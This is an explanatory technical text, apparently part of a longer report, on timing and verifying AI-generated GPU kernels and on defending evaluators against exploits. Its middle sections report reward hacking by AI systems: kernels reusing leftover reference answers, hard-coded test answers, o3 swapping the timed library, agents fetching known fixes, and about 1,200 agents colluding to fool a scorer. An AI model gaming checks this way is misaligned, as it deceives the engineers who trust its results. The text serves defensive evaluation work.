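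The first few runs are usually slower because the software may still be compiling code and the chip may not have reached its full clock speed. Evaluators discard these *warm-up* runs. MLC's *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance*, a guide for kernel developers, reports that on Nvidia's B200 the times for one matrix multiplication were still falling after 50 runs and had settled by 500. According to *KernelBand* (2025), Triton's standard timing function warms up for 100 milliseconds, then times runs for one second and returns the median.

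The median is useful because single runs vary. In one of MLC's examples, 20 measurements of the same operation ranged from 103.1 to 131.2 microseconds, with a median of 105.2. An evaluator that timed only one run could have recorded a time 25% above the median.

Repeated runs on the same input can also make a kernel look faster than it would be in real use. A GPU keeps recently used data in a fast cache, so after the first run the kernel may not have to fetch its input from main memory. As Mao explains in *CUDA Performance Hot VS Cold Measurement*, a real application might supply new data on every call and run more slowly. The evaluator can clear the cache before each run, for example by writing 256 MB of unrelated data. Clearing it is not always realistic, though, because a kernel's input may already be in the cache in real use if another kernel has just produced it.

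Very short kernels are harder to time accurately, because the work around them can take longer than they do. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), a comparison of programming languages for GPUs, describes a kernel whose slowest runs appeared to take four times as long as normal. The kernel's own running time was steady, and the delay came from the CPU, which took about 130 microseconds to wake up after the GPU had finished. Timing several launches together and dividing the total by their number fixed the problem. *Xe-Forge* (2026), a system that optimises kernels for Intel's GPUs, instead runs an unrelated matrix multiplication on the GPU first, so that the CPU has time to queue the timer before a short kernel ends.

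### When a bad measurement picks the wrong kernel

A timing error can change the ranking of candidates if it affects some more than others, as many errors do. In *What Irregularity Costs*, the GPU's clock rose from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz within one session. If an evaluator had run all tests of one kernel before the rise and all tests of another after it, the clock change alone could have made the second look up to 1.8 times as fast. Alternating between the kernels gives both a similar share of slow and fast periods.

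Other programs on the same GPU can also change the order. Sharing is tempting, because timing takes up little of an evaluation. In a typical workload that Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured for *KREX*, start-up and compilation took 81% of the time, the correctness check 10% and the timed runs 8.5%. Reserving a GPU for the whole evaluation leaves it idle most of the time. But when 64 agents shared GPUs without protection, the ranking of the two fastest candidates for one task reversed:

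| | Running alone | On shared GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 49.0 µs | 53.9 µs |
| Candidate B | 50.3 µs | 49.3 µs |

An agent that used the measurements from the shared hardware would have kept the slower kernel. Sharing the hardware reversed six of the ten pairwise comparisons among the leading candidates, whereas a second run without sharing reproduced the original order. More repeats would not have helped, because interference mostly adds time and doesn't average out.

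KREX lets evaluations share a GPU while they compile and check results, and pauses the others while it times one. This raised evaluations per hour by up to 3.4 times. For kernels that ran longer than 0.1 milliseconds, 95% of measurements were at most 3.9% too high. That is accurate enough to find large improvements, but the measurements could still put two kernels that differ by 2.6%, like A and B, in the wrong order.

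A long search also introduces bias, because keeping the fastest of a thousand measured times favours kernels that got a lucky measurement. Timing the finalists again, alone and in alternating order, removes most of this bias. These errors waste computing time and may lead engineers to replace a good kernel with a slower one, but they do not let a wrong kernel pass the correctness check.

### AlphaEvolve and computing on encrypted data

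Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The data's owner decrypts the result and gets the same answer the computation would have given on the original data.

Computing on encrypted data takes hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times as much work as computing on ordinary data, so faster kernels matter. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, May 2026) covers two encryption schemes. TFHE encrypts single bits or short integers. Its slowest operation is *bootstrapping*, which removes the random noise that builds up in encrypted data during computation. CKKS encrypts a list of numbers at once. The team optimised two of its basic operations, multiplying two lists element by element and rotating a list, which shifts every number to a new position.

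AlphaEvolve started its search from code that experts had already optimised. The search used 100 of Google's TPUv5e chips and took less than 24 hours. The evaluator compiled each candidate, checked it and ran it on a real TPU. A candidate's score was its negative running time, excluding compilation, so faster kernels scored higher. The evaluator also returned profiler data on how well the kernel used the chip's processors and memory.

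To check correctness for TFHE, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate on them, decrypted the results and compared them with the expected values. For CKKS, it used a fixed set of encrypted inputs with known encrypted outputs, which AlphaEvolve never saw. Gorantala and colleagues do not report the size of this set.

The evaluator separately checked that the encryption was secure. Weaker encryption parameters, such as the size of the numbers involved, often make the computation faster, so a search that can change them and is rewarded only for speed will tend to weaken the encryption. The evaluator used a standard tool that estimates how much work the best known attacks would need, and required at least 128-bit security, or about 2¹²⁸ steps. It also ran long chains of encrypted operations to rule out parameters that would let noise grow until decryption failed.

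This check covers only the parameters, so it would not detect code whose running time reveals something about a secret key. That risk is smaller here because the kernels work on encrypted data, which is why Gorantala and colleagues chose this kind of encryption as a first case. Code that handles secret keys directly would need further checks.

| Operation | Before | After | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
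| TFHE bootstrapping | 10 ms | 4 ms | 2.5× |
| CKKS rotation | 4.85 ms | 3.71 ms | 1.31× |
| CKKS multiplication | 6.34 ms | 5.36 ms | 1.18× |

Three edits produced most of the gain in bootstrapping. AlphaEvolve rewrote a loop to handle eight steps at a time, so the chip could load shared data once and reuse it, which saved about 2 ms. It also split a large array in two, which let the chip load one part while computing on the other and saved another 1.5 ms. The third edit removed a conversion between number formats and saved nearly 3 ms.

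The team's choice of what to time affected the outcome. At first they had AlphaEvolve optimise only polynomial multiplication, one step of bootstrapping, but this did not make bootstrapping as a whole faster. When they let AlphaEvolve change more of the code and timed the complete operation, the time fell from 10 to 5.6 ms.

The explanation for the CKKS rotation's speedup is less complete. Gorantala and colleagues attribute it mainly to splitting an array in one stage of the computation, which fell from 12% to 4% of the running time. By these figures, that stage accounts for less than half of the time saved.

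### A gap in the tests

An early version of the TFHE evaluator accepted wrong programs. The team was optimising logic gates, which TFHE implements as a lookup table whose three input bits have eight combinations, and the tests did not cover every value in the table. If the table should return 1 only when all three bits are 1, a program that always returned an encrypted 0 would be right for the other seven combinations. It would also be extremely fast, because it would do no work. If the tests omitted the eighth combination, the search would select this program.

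The team changed the evaluator to check every value in the table, which takes little time because there are so few. The check is complete only for the unencrypted bits. Encryption adds random noise, so the same bit has an enormous number of encrypted forms, and the tests can try only some of them.

### An edit that is correct only for small numbers

The correctness of an edit can depend on a fact that isn't in the edited lines. For example, the original code converted one of the inputs to 8-bit integers before multiplying. AlphaEvolve removed this conversion, which left that input in bf16, the 16-bit format described earlier.

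bf16 stores eight significant binary digits. Every whole number from 0 to 255 fits in eight digits, so bf16 represents all of them exactly. The number 256 also fits, because it is a power of two. The first whole number that doesn't fit is 257:

| Number | In binary | Stored in bf16 as |
|---|---|---|
| 255 | 11111111 | 255 |
| 256 | 100000000 | 256 |
| 257 | 100000001 | 256 |
| 258 | 100000010 | 258 |
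| 259 | 100000011 | 260 |

The edit is therefore correct only if the input never contains a number that bf16 would round. Programmers call such a condition a *precondition*. It holds in Jaxite, the library Google was optimising, because an earlier step splits large numbers into pieces between 0 and 255.

If an engineer later changed the earlier step to produce pieces between 0 and 511, a quarter of the possible values, the odd numbers from 257 to 511, would be rounded. The existing tests might miss this. Decryption is designed to remove small errors, so a test that compares only decrypted results can pass even when the encrypted numbers are slightly wrong. A check that every piece is at most 255 would catch the problem immediately.

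If all the test inputs satisfy a precondition, tests on the TPU cannot distinguish an edit that relies on it from one that is always correct. Somebody has to work out where the inputs come from to determine whether the precondition will always hold. At Google, a programmer reviewed the best program before adding it to the library. Gorantala and colleagues would like to replace part of this review with an automatic check that the old and new code are equivalent, but they call this an unsolved research problem.

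### One operation on three kinds of chip

Meta runs its recommendation models on GPUs from Nvidia and AMD and on its own AI chip, MTIA. Each type of chip needs its own kernels, which Meta now generates with a system called KernelEvolve. The system scores each candidate kernel by dividing PyTorch's running time by the kernel's. A candidate that fails to compile, crashes or returns wrong results scores zero.

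*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system that wrote kernels for 160 basic PyTorch operations, such as addition and cosine, on each of three chips, Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI350 and Meta's MTIA v3. All 480 kernels passed, but the test only checked that their outputs matched PyTorch's within a tolerance, so some may still be wrong. MTIA's design is largely absent from the models' training data, so Meta adds documentation about the chip to the prompt. The system also solved all 250 KernelBench tasks.

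The gain from a generated kernel varied widely between chips. For a one-dimensional convolution that Meta uses in production, engineers already had a faster workaround based on PyTorch's two-dimensional version:

| Chip | Speed relative to the standard version | Speed relative to the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1.77× | 1.35× |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.30× | 1.62× |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75× | 1.25× |
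| AMD MI350 | 2.54× | 1.06× |
| MTIA v3 | 6.54× | 4.71× |

The profiler showed that the gain on the H100 came from launching fewer kernels. PyTorch's standard version launched five, three of which only rearranged data in memory, while KernelEvolve's version launched two. The new kernel is also specialised for the array sizes that Meta uses. On a much larger array not used in the search, it ran at half the speed of the workaround. Meta therefore selects a kernel according to the chip and the array size, and uses the standard libraries where the generated kernel is slower.

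### Why one chip can hide a bug that another exposes

Testing on several chips can also reveal errors, especially *races*. A race occurs when two threads use the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing in the program determines which goes first. The outcome then depends on how the chip schedules its threads, which varies between chips.

Suppose one thread writes the number 7 to memory, and on the next line another thread in the same warp reads it. If the chip runs the warp in lockstep, every thread finishes the first line before any starts the second, so the read always returns 7 and the kernel passes every test. Newer Nvidia GPUs can let threads in a warp advance separately, so the read may happen before the write. Group size matters too, because 64 threads that run together on some AMD chips form two warps on an Nvidia chip, and either warp may run first.

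In *WarpDRF*, Chen, Cogumbreiro and colleagues (2026) found a mistake of this type in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models. Some threads in a warp write to shared memory. The warp then performs a *shuffle*, in which threads exchange values directly, and afterwards reads the shared memory. The programmer apparently assumed that the writes would be finished after the shuffle, but a shuffle guarantees only the exchange itself, so a thread may still read an old value. A barrier that also orders memory accesses would fix this.

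Chen and colleagues ran thousands of small test programs on 16 combinations of chip and software to find out which assumptions are safe. Nvidia's CUDA gave the weakest guarantees. They then analysed the 95 llama.cpp kernels that use operations like the shuffle. Most met the conditions for running safely on all the tested systems, but three contained previously unreported races.

Scheduling can also determine whether a kernel finishes. If one group of threads waits for a signal from a second group, the kernel works on a chip that runs both at once but hangs on one that starts the second group only after the first has ended. Programmers often write such code without any official guarantee, according to *Specifying and Testing GPU Workgroup Progress Models* (2021). It usually works on the GPUs they test, but it can fail on others, or on the same GPU after a compiler update.

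Adding more chips helps only if they differ in a way that affects the bug. Sarkar ran 26 kernels, 10 of them faulty, on five Nvidia GPUs and got the same verdicts on each. The bugs were mistakes such as wrong padding, which give the same wrong result under any schedule. Chips from different manufacturers are better for finding races, although the tests may still miss a rare ordering.

Tools that look for races directly can detect them without a wrong result, but they also miss some. Nvidia's race checker found two of the five races in Singh and colleagues' collection, both in shared memory, and missed the three in the GPU's main memory. Some races never affect the output on any chip. *LARK* (2026), a system that proves properties of kernels, rejected a softmax kernel because of one such race, in which the program discards the value it reads.

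## When the search finds gaps in the checker

A check that works well on one programmer's code can fail when an automated search submits thousands of programs to it. The programmer is trying to meet the specification, so most mistakes are accidental, and tests catch many of them. A search keeps whatever scores highest. If some wrong program can outscore every correct one, a long search will probably find and keep it.

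### From one candidate to ten thousand

Suppose each random input has a 1% chance of exposing a wrong program. By the formula given earlier for random tests, (1 − *e*)ⁿ, the program has just under a 1% chance of passing 459 inputs. If a search produces 10,000 such programs, about 99 will pass.

The chance that at least one of *N* wrong programs passes is at most the sum of their separate chances. To keep it below a limit δ, the evaluator needs enough inputs *n* that

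*N*(1 − *e*)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means *n* ≥ ln(*N*/δ) / −ln(1 − *e*).

For 10,000 wrong programs and a limit of 1%, the checker needs about 1,375 inputs. Ten times as many candidates would require only about 229 more inputs, so the number of candidates is not the main difficulty.

A bigger problem is that the search picks the fastest program that passes, and skipping work makes a program faster. Suppose 2,000 correct programs pass along with the 99 wrong ones. A program picked at random from this group would be wrong about 5% of the time. But if the wrong ones are faster because they skip work, the fastest program is certain to be wrong.

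In GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software libraries, one task was to fetch rows from a table more quickly when their numbers are consecutive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote code that checked only the first, middle and last numbers in the list. For rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, those three numbers match the ones in a consecutive list from 0 to 4, so the code returns row 3 instead of row 7. The benchmark's tests included no list of this kind.

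The calculation also assumes that the candidates don't depend on the test inputs. That would be true if the evaluator returned only "fail" until the first program passed, because the search would get no information about the inputs. Evaluators for evolutionary search return scores and error messages, and many reuse the same inputs throughout a run, so later candidates can fit those inputs. At the extreme, a program that stores the answers to all 1,375 inputs passes every test and fails on almost all other inputs.

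Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system scores well by exploiting a gap in the evaluator instead of doing the intended task. It doesn't require a language model or intent to deceive. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes an experiment with GenProg, a program-repair system from 2012 that made random edits. Its task was to sort a list, but the checker only tested whether the output was in order, so GenProg returned an empty list. The US standards agency NIST likewise defines cheating in evaluations by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model understood that intention.

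### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used evolutionary search to write GPU kernels. The company said its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch (Halfacree 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). Sakana AI had already caught the system reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run and had thrown out the affected measurements. It also published more than 17,000 kernels, so outsiders could test them.

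According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a user on X soon reported a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI blamed a subtle mistake in Sakana AI's code. Sakana AI then published a correction, which *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces. The company thanked a reader, @main_horse, for testing the kernels, and said that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana AI apologised, tightened its evaluator and promised a revised paper.

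Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a common exploit of this type. The reference implementation runs first and leaves the right answers in the GPU's memory. If the evaluator then reads the candidate's output from the same memory, a kernel that does nothing appears correct and runs extremely fast.

The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports results from running the search on 200 KernelBench tasks. The kernels averaged 3.13 times the speed of PyTorch, but only 1.49 times after the researchers excluded tasks with loopholes. Some kernels had passed KernelBench's check with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. The drop in the average doesn't show how many kernels relied on loopholes, because excluding a task also removes any real speedup on it.

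Many of the loopholes were in the tasks themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, filtered out 43 KernelBench tasks, some of which had an answer that did not depend on the input. For example, the mean of a softmax is always 1 divided by the number of elements, because the outputs add up to 1. A kernel that returns this constant is functionally equivalent to the reference on finite inputs and would be useful to an engineer who needed that number, but its speed is not evidence of whether the model can write a fast softmax.

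Lange and colleagues built a benchmark, robust-kbench, that runs each kernel with several sets of inputs and starting weights. It also covers the *backward pass*, which calculates how to adjust a model's weights in training. On these tasks, their best kernels for the forward calculation ran about 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

### Gaps in a mathematical checker

AlphaEvolve has exploited gaps in its evaluators too. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* and observed this behavior, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some gaps came from using cheap, unreliable language models within a problem's setup, and others from checkers that tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere.

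Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. The function cos(2000π*x*) equals 1 at all these points but is negative on half the interval.

Testing 20 random points instead would almost certainly expose this function, since the chance that all 20 fall in the positive half is about one in a million. But a function that dips below zero only in a very narrow gap would still pass. A sound check needs a bound on how fast the function can change. If the function changes by at most *L* per unit and the points are *h* apart, it cannot reach zero between them as long as every tested value is above *Lh*/2. Here *Lh*/2 is about 3.14 and the tested values are 1, so the checker would reject the function.

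### How often current agents cheat

The AI safety company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports further results from the same test:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
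| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The uncertainty is large. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also counts behaviour that has little to do with fooling a test. In one run, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often a model's code changes exploit an evaluator.

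Even a low rate of cheating matters in a long search. If a model cheated in 0.8% of independent attempts, 100 attempts would have a 55% chance of including at least one cheat, and a search that rewarded the cheat would base later attempts on it.

Faulty tests make agents more likely to cheat. Gabor and colleagues gave three coding agents 154 difficult problems from programming contests, along with visible tests that the agents could read and edit. In nine problems, the tests contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several valid answers. One asks for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions, but for the input 1, the tests accept only the pair 20250126 and 1. The agents wrote expected answers into their code on 22% to 44% of these nine problems, and on at most 2.1% of the other 145. The agents used models from 2025, and nine problems is a small sample, but the difference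 is large and gives engineers another reason to remove tests that reject correct programs.

### Running the grader in a separate process

The simplest evaluators load a candidate into the same process as the code that tests it. The two then share memory, so the candidate can change the comparison, the timer or the reference. In another GSO task, OpenAI's o3 altered how Python starts up, and the benchmark then timed a different copy of the NumPy library from the one o3 was supposed to improve.

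A safer evaluator divides the work between two processes:

1. The grader generates the inputs and keeps the reference results to itself.
2. It sends only the inputs to a second process, which runs the candidate under an account with no access to the grader's files.
3. The second process returns plain numbers. It should not return Python objects, because loading a stored object can run code hidden in it.
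4. The grader checks the size and format of the output, compares it with the reference and decides the verdict.

Timing is the hard part because a kernel may finish in 50 microseconds, which is too short to time reliably through messages between processes. The evaluator therefore often runs its timer in the same process as the candidate, where the candidate can interfere with it. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab has seen kernels that did their work in one GPU queue while the evaluator timed another.

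The grader can check the reported times by timing a large batch of runs from outside. Ten thousand runs of 50 microseconds take half a second, so a one-millisecond message delay adds only 0.2%. If the outside measurement is much longer than the reported times add up to, something is wrong. None of this helps against weak tests, because even a perfectly isolated grader accepts a wrong program that gives the right answer on every test.

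### New inputs and held-out tests

If the grader draws its inputs only after a candidate is final, the candidate cannot contain the answers. In an evolutionary search, the grader can draw a new batch for each generation and test every candidate in that generation on it, so their scores remain comparable. The random number generator has to run in the grader's process, because a candidate that could read or reset it could predict the inputs.

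New inputs expose only errors that the input generator can trigger. The kernel without ReLU in the earlier example passes any number of tests on positive numbers. The new version of KernelBench therefore includes a function that draws inputs from several distributions, such as ones with only positive numbers or with more extreme values. The benchmark's tasks still use a normal distribution unless the user changes it.

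Engineers can rarely generate new tests for a repository at random, but they can hold some back. For each problem, Gabor and colleagues hid 30% of the tests, up to ten. Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one:

| Reason | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking, such as stored answers | 7 |
| A shortcut that works only for some inputs | 3 |
| A correct but slow algorithm | 3 |
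| An overlooked special case | 1 |

No solution with stored answers passed all the hidden tests on any problem with sound tests. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts did pass them all, because the hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps. One of Claude Code's shortcuts tried every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for large ones, on the assumption that 0 was usually the answer.

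Held-out tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If each wrong finalist has a 10% chance of passing them and an engineer tries 20 wrong finalists, the chance that at least one passes is 88%. The engineer can keep a second set for the final decision and use it only once.

### Clearing memory and stored results

To prevent leftover answers from passing, the evaluator can fill the output memory with NaN before the candidate kernel runs. Any element the kernel fails to write stays NaN and fails the comparison. Running the candidate before the reference also removes the most obvious source of leftover correct answers.

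Filling memory with NaN protects only that memory, and a kernel can also read old data from elsewhere on the chip. Wafer, a startup that works with model-written kernels, found one that requested too much shared memory and read whatever was stored beyond the limit. Wafer now runs each kernel repeatedly and rejects it if any bit of the output changes between runs. This check would also reject kernels whose threads add numbers in a varying order, though many users accept such kernels. Wafer also empties PyTorch's memory cache between timing runs, but this is weaker protection than filling the memory with NaN because it releases the memory without necessarily overwriting it.

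Programs can also store results themselves and return them on later runs. An evaluator that checks a kernel once and then times it on the same input cannot detect whether the timed runs did any work. To prevent this, the evaluator can change the input before each timed run and check a random selection of the timed outputs. Preparing and storing the extra inputs takes time and memory. The selection must also be unpredictable, or a candidate could do the work only on the runs that will be checked.

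### Limits on plausible speed

An evaluator can also use the hardware limit described earlier to reject kernels with impossible reported times. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the limit for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in bf16 on Nvidia's H100. The multiplication requires about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds but can happen at the same time. The evaluator can therefore reject any kernel with a reported time below 0.138 milliseconds if the kernel uses the standard method and number format.

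Hari and colleagues used such limits to detect kernels that skipped the intended work. They also gave the calculation to a model that reviewed the kernels, as a description of the expected work. Without this filtering, their reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times too high.

Speed limits catch only extreme cases. If the reference takes 0.5 milliseconds, a kernel that skips 60% of the work and takes 0.2 milliseconds is still slower than the limit, so it passes. A limit derived from the reference's method instead of the task can also reject a correct kernel. Sakana AI reported a speedup of about 57 times for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, in which every entry off the diagonal is zero. Multiplying two general *n* × *n* matrices by the standard method takes *n*³ multiplications, but multiplying by a diagonal matrix takes only *n*². A limit based on *n*³ would have rejected this legitimate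 shortcut.

### Closing off the history and the network

In benchmarks built from old bugs, the correct patch already exists and an agent may be able to find it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined this at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the public web and sometimes from the repository's history.

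Jain then removed the history before each run and restored it only for scoring. A proxy blocked the network except for a list of sites that supply software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, the score of Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. On a second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the order of the models changed as well:

| Model | Open | Sealed |
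|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

If the auditor was right, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in about 55% of all SWE-bench Pro tasks, yet blocking the web lowered its score by only 14 points. It could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Part of the drop may also come from losing access to documentation that an honest programmer would use, rather than from losing access to the fixes.

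A model can still get the fix in a sealed environment. A package site may offer a later release that contains it, or the model may remember it from training. Installed software can also reveal that a fix exists. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce a bug in the program jq, but the installed copy was newer than the fix. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

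Companies often want an agent to copy a published fix, but copying distorts the measurement. A company that relies on the open score will overestimate how well the agent repairs bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

### Sandboxing code that nobody has checked

An evaluator has to run programs before anyone knows whether they are safe. A *sandbox* limits the damage they can do. It is usually a container that has no passwords, access keys or network connection, holds read-only copies of the files it needs, and caps processor time, memory and storage. Sakana AI gave similar advice in August 2024 for an earlier system, The AI Scientist, according to *research ai model unexpectedly modified its own code to extend runtime* (2024).

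Scanning the code for forbidden operations, as Google Cloud's validation gate does, can reject obvious cases with little computation before the sandbox runs the rest. It cannot replace the sandbox because, by Rice's theorem, no scanner can recognise every program that would do something forbidden.

Containers can also fail to isolate programs, because all containers on a machine share its operating system and a flaw there can let a program out. A virtual machine runs its own operating system and separates programs better, but it takes longer to start, and kernels that need a real GPU still need access to the hardware. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages and worked together to fool a benchmark's automated scorer, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*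 (2026).

A sandbox also doesn't protect the verdict if the grader runs inside it, because code that cannot reach the company's network may still be able to change its own score.

### Detecting exploits that get through

Some exploits will get past all these defences, so several groups use language models to look for them in finished code. Gabor and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. It missed 2 of the 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking, both on problems with faulty tests, and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other submissions. Human reviewers mostly looked at submissions that one of the automated methods had flagged, so other cases may have gone undetected.

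On METR's longer and more complex tasks, a detector also missed 16.7% of the cheating runs, but it wrongly flagged 4.6% of the honest ones. When cheating is rare, false alarms can outnumber the cheating runs it catches. If 100 of 10,000 candidates cheat, a detector with these rates catches about 83 of them and flags about 455 honest ones, so somebody has to read about 538 programs to find the 83.

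GSO's HackDetector gives the judge more information. GPT-5 receives the tests, the model's patch, an expert's patch for the same task and a list of criteria. It judges each patch several times, and HackDetector uses the majority verdict. HackDetector classified about 30% of attempts as reward hacks, and 18% of all attempts were hacks that had passed the correctness tests. Hacks that also achieved at least 95% of the expert's speedup made up 1% to 5% of all attempts.

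The GSO team tuned HackDetector by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand, but they don't report how often it misses a hack, so it is unclear whether it is more accurate than the judge in EvilGenie. HackDetector also needs an expert's solution, which doesn't exist when a company speeds up its own code for the first time.

Researchers can avoid relying on a judge by planting loopholes themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable loopholes to programming tasks, so that software can automatically recognise when an agent uses one. This reliably measures how often agents use the planted loopholes but does not detect any others.

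Asking the model whether it tried to cheat is less reliable. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time.

Once engineers find an exploit, marking it as a failure may not be enough. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

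Vaid did not test an evolutionary search, but AlphaEvolve's prompts also contain earlier programs and their scores, so a cautious engineer would delete from the database any programs that rely on a known exploit and any descendants that still contain it. After fixing the evaluator, the engineer would need to rerun the remaining programs, because their stored scores come from the old version.

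## Checking equivalence for all inputs by symbolic execution

A wrong program can pass any finite set of tests, and a long search tends to find such a program. An evaluator can avoid relying on particular inputs by running the candidate and its reference on variables instead of numbers, which is called *symbolic execution*. Each program's output is then a formula, and the evaluator checks whether the two formulas are equal.

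### Running a program on variables

Vu and Tan explain the method behind RACER, their kernel checker, with two short programs much like these:

```
A:  total = x + y
    result = total * total
B:  result = x**2 + 2*x*y + y**2
```

An ordinary test might set *x* to 3 and *y* to 4 and get 49 from both programs. A symbolic executor keeps *x* and *y* as symbols. After the first line of A, `total` holds the formula *x* + *y*, and after the second, `result` holds (*x* + *y*)². In B, `result` holds *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*². A computer algebra system (software that manipulates formulas) then subtracts one formula from the other and expands the brackets. Every term cancels, so A and B agree for all real numbers. The check of Strassen's multiplication scheme worked the same way.

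Now suppose a model proposes a faulty version that leaves out the factor of 2:

```
C:  result = x**2 + x*y + y**2
```

Subtracting C's formula from A's leaves *xy*, not 0, so the programs return different numbers for some input. With *x* = *y* = 1, A returns 4 and C returns 3. If either variable is 0, the programs return the same number, so a test suite with only such inputs would accept C.

Branches make the method harder. When a program does one thing for positive *x* and another for negative *x*, the tool has to follow both paths and compare the formulas under each condition. Thirty independent branches give more than a billion paths. Practical tools therefore limit the programs they accept or the number of steps they follow.

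### Circuits and compilers

Chip designers routinely use equivalence checking to show that two descriptions of a circuit behave identically. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, which is too many to try, but a tool can analyze the circuit's logic instead.

Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed *translation validation* for compilers in 1998. Proving that a compiler is always correct is very hard, so a separate tool compares the program before and after each translation, without relying on how the compiler works. The same idea suits language models, because nobody can prove that a model always writes correct code, but a tool can check each program it writes.

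Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) built Alive2, a translation validator for LLVM, a widely used compiler system. Alive2 turns the old and new code into logical constraints and passes them to an *SMT solver*, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of constraints or proves that none exist. The translation is correct if no input can make the two versions produce different results. Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's unit tests and found 47 new bugs, 28 of which developers had fixed by publication.

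Alive2 checks each loop only up to a fixed number of iterations, so its checks are sound only for executions within that bound. If the bound is 8 and an error first appears in iteration 9, Alive2 will miss it.

### Random tests in exact arithmetic

Expanding large formulas can take too long. Testing them on random numbers is faster, and if the arithmetic is exact, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the chance of missing a difference.

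The lemma concerns polynomials, which are formulas built from addition, subtraction and multiplication. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, so *xy* and *x*² both have degree 2. If a polynomial of degree *d* is not the zero polynomial, and each variable gets a random value from a set of *s* numbers, the result is 0 with probability at most

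*d*/*s*.

To keep numbers small without rounding them, a tool can work *modulo* a prime number *p*, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 70 is 29. There are 101 possible remainders, so a random test of A against C misses the difference *xy* with probability at most 2/101, or about 2% (exactly 201 of the 10,201 possible pairs). The probability that three independent tests all miss it is about 8 in a million. With the prime 2,147,483,647, the probability that a single test misses it is less than one in a billion.

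Five passes on ordinary random inputs, by contrast, excluded only failure rates above about 45%, because there was no known lower bound on how often a wrong kernel fails. The lemma guarantees that, modulo 101, a wrong formula of degree 2 fails on at least 98% of inputs. Freivalds' test for matrix products is a special case with degree 1 and two possible values, so it misses a wrong product for at most half of the random vectors.

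The prime must also be large enough. If two formulas differ by 101*x*, the difference is always 0 modulo 101, so no number of tests will reveal it.

### Mirage and the problem of exponentials

*Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to GPU programs. Mirage is a conventional search program, not a language model, but it also generates many candidates and needs a quick way to reject the wrong ones. It rearranges the operations in part of an AI model and combines them into new kernels. On six common operations, these kernels ran 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as the best existing versions.

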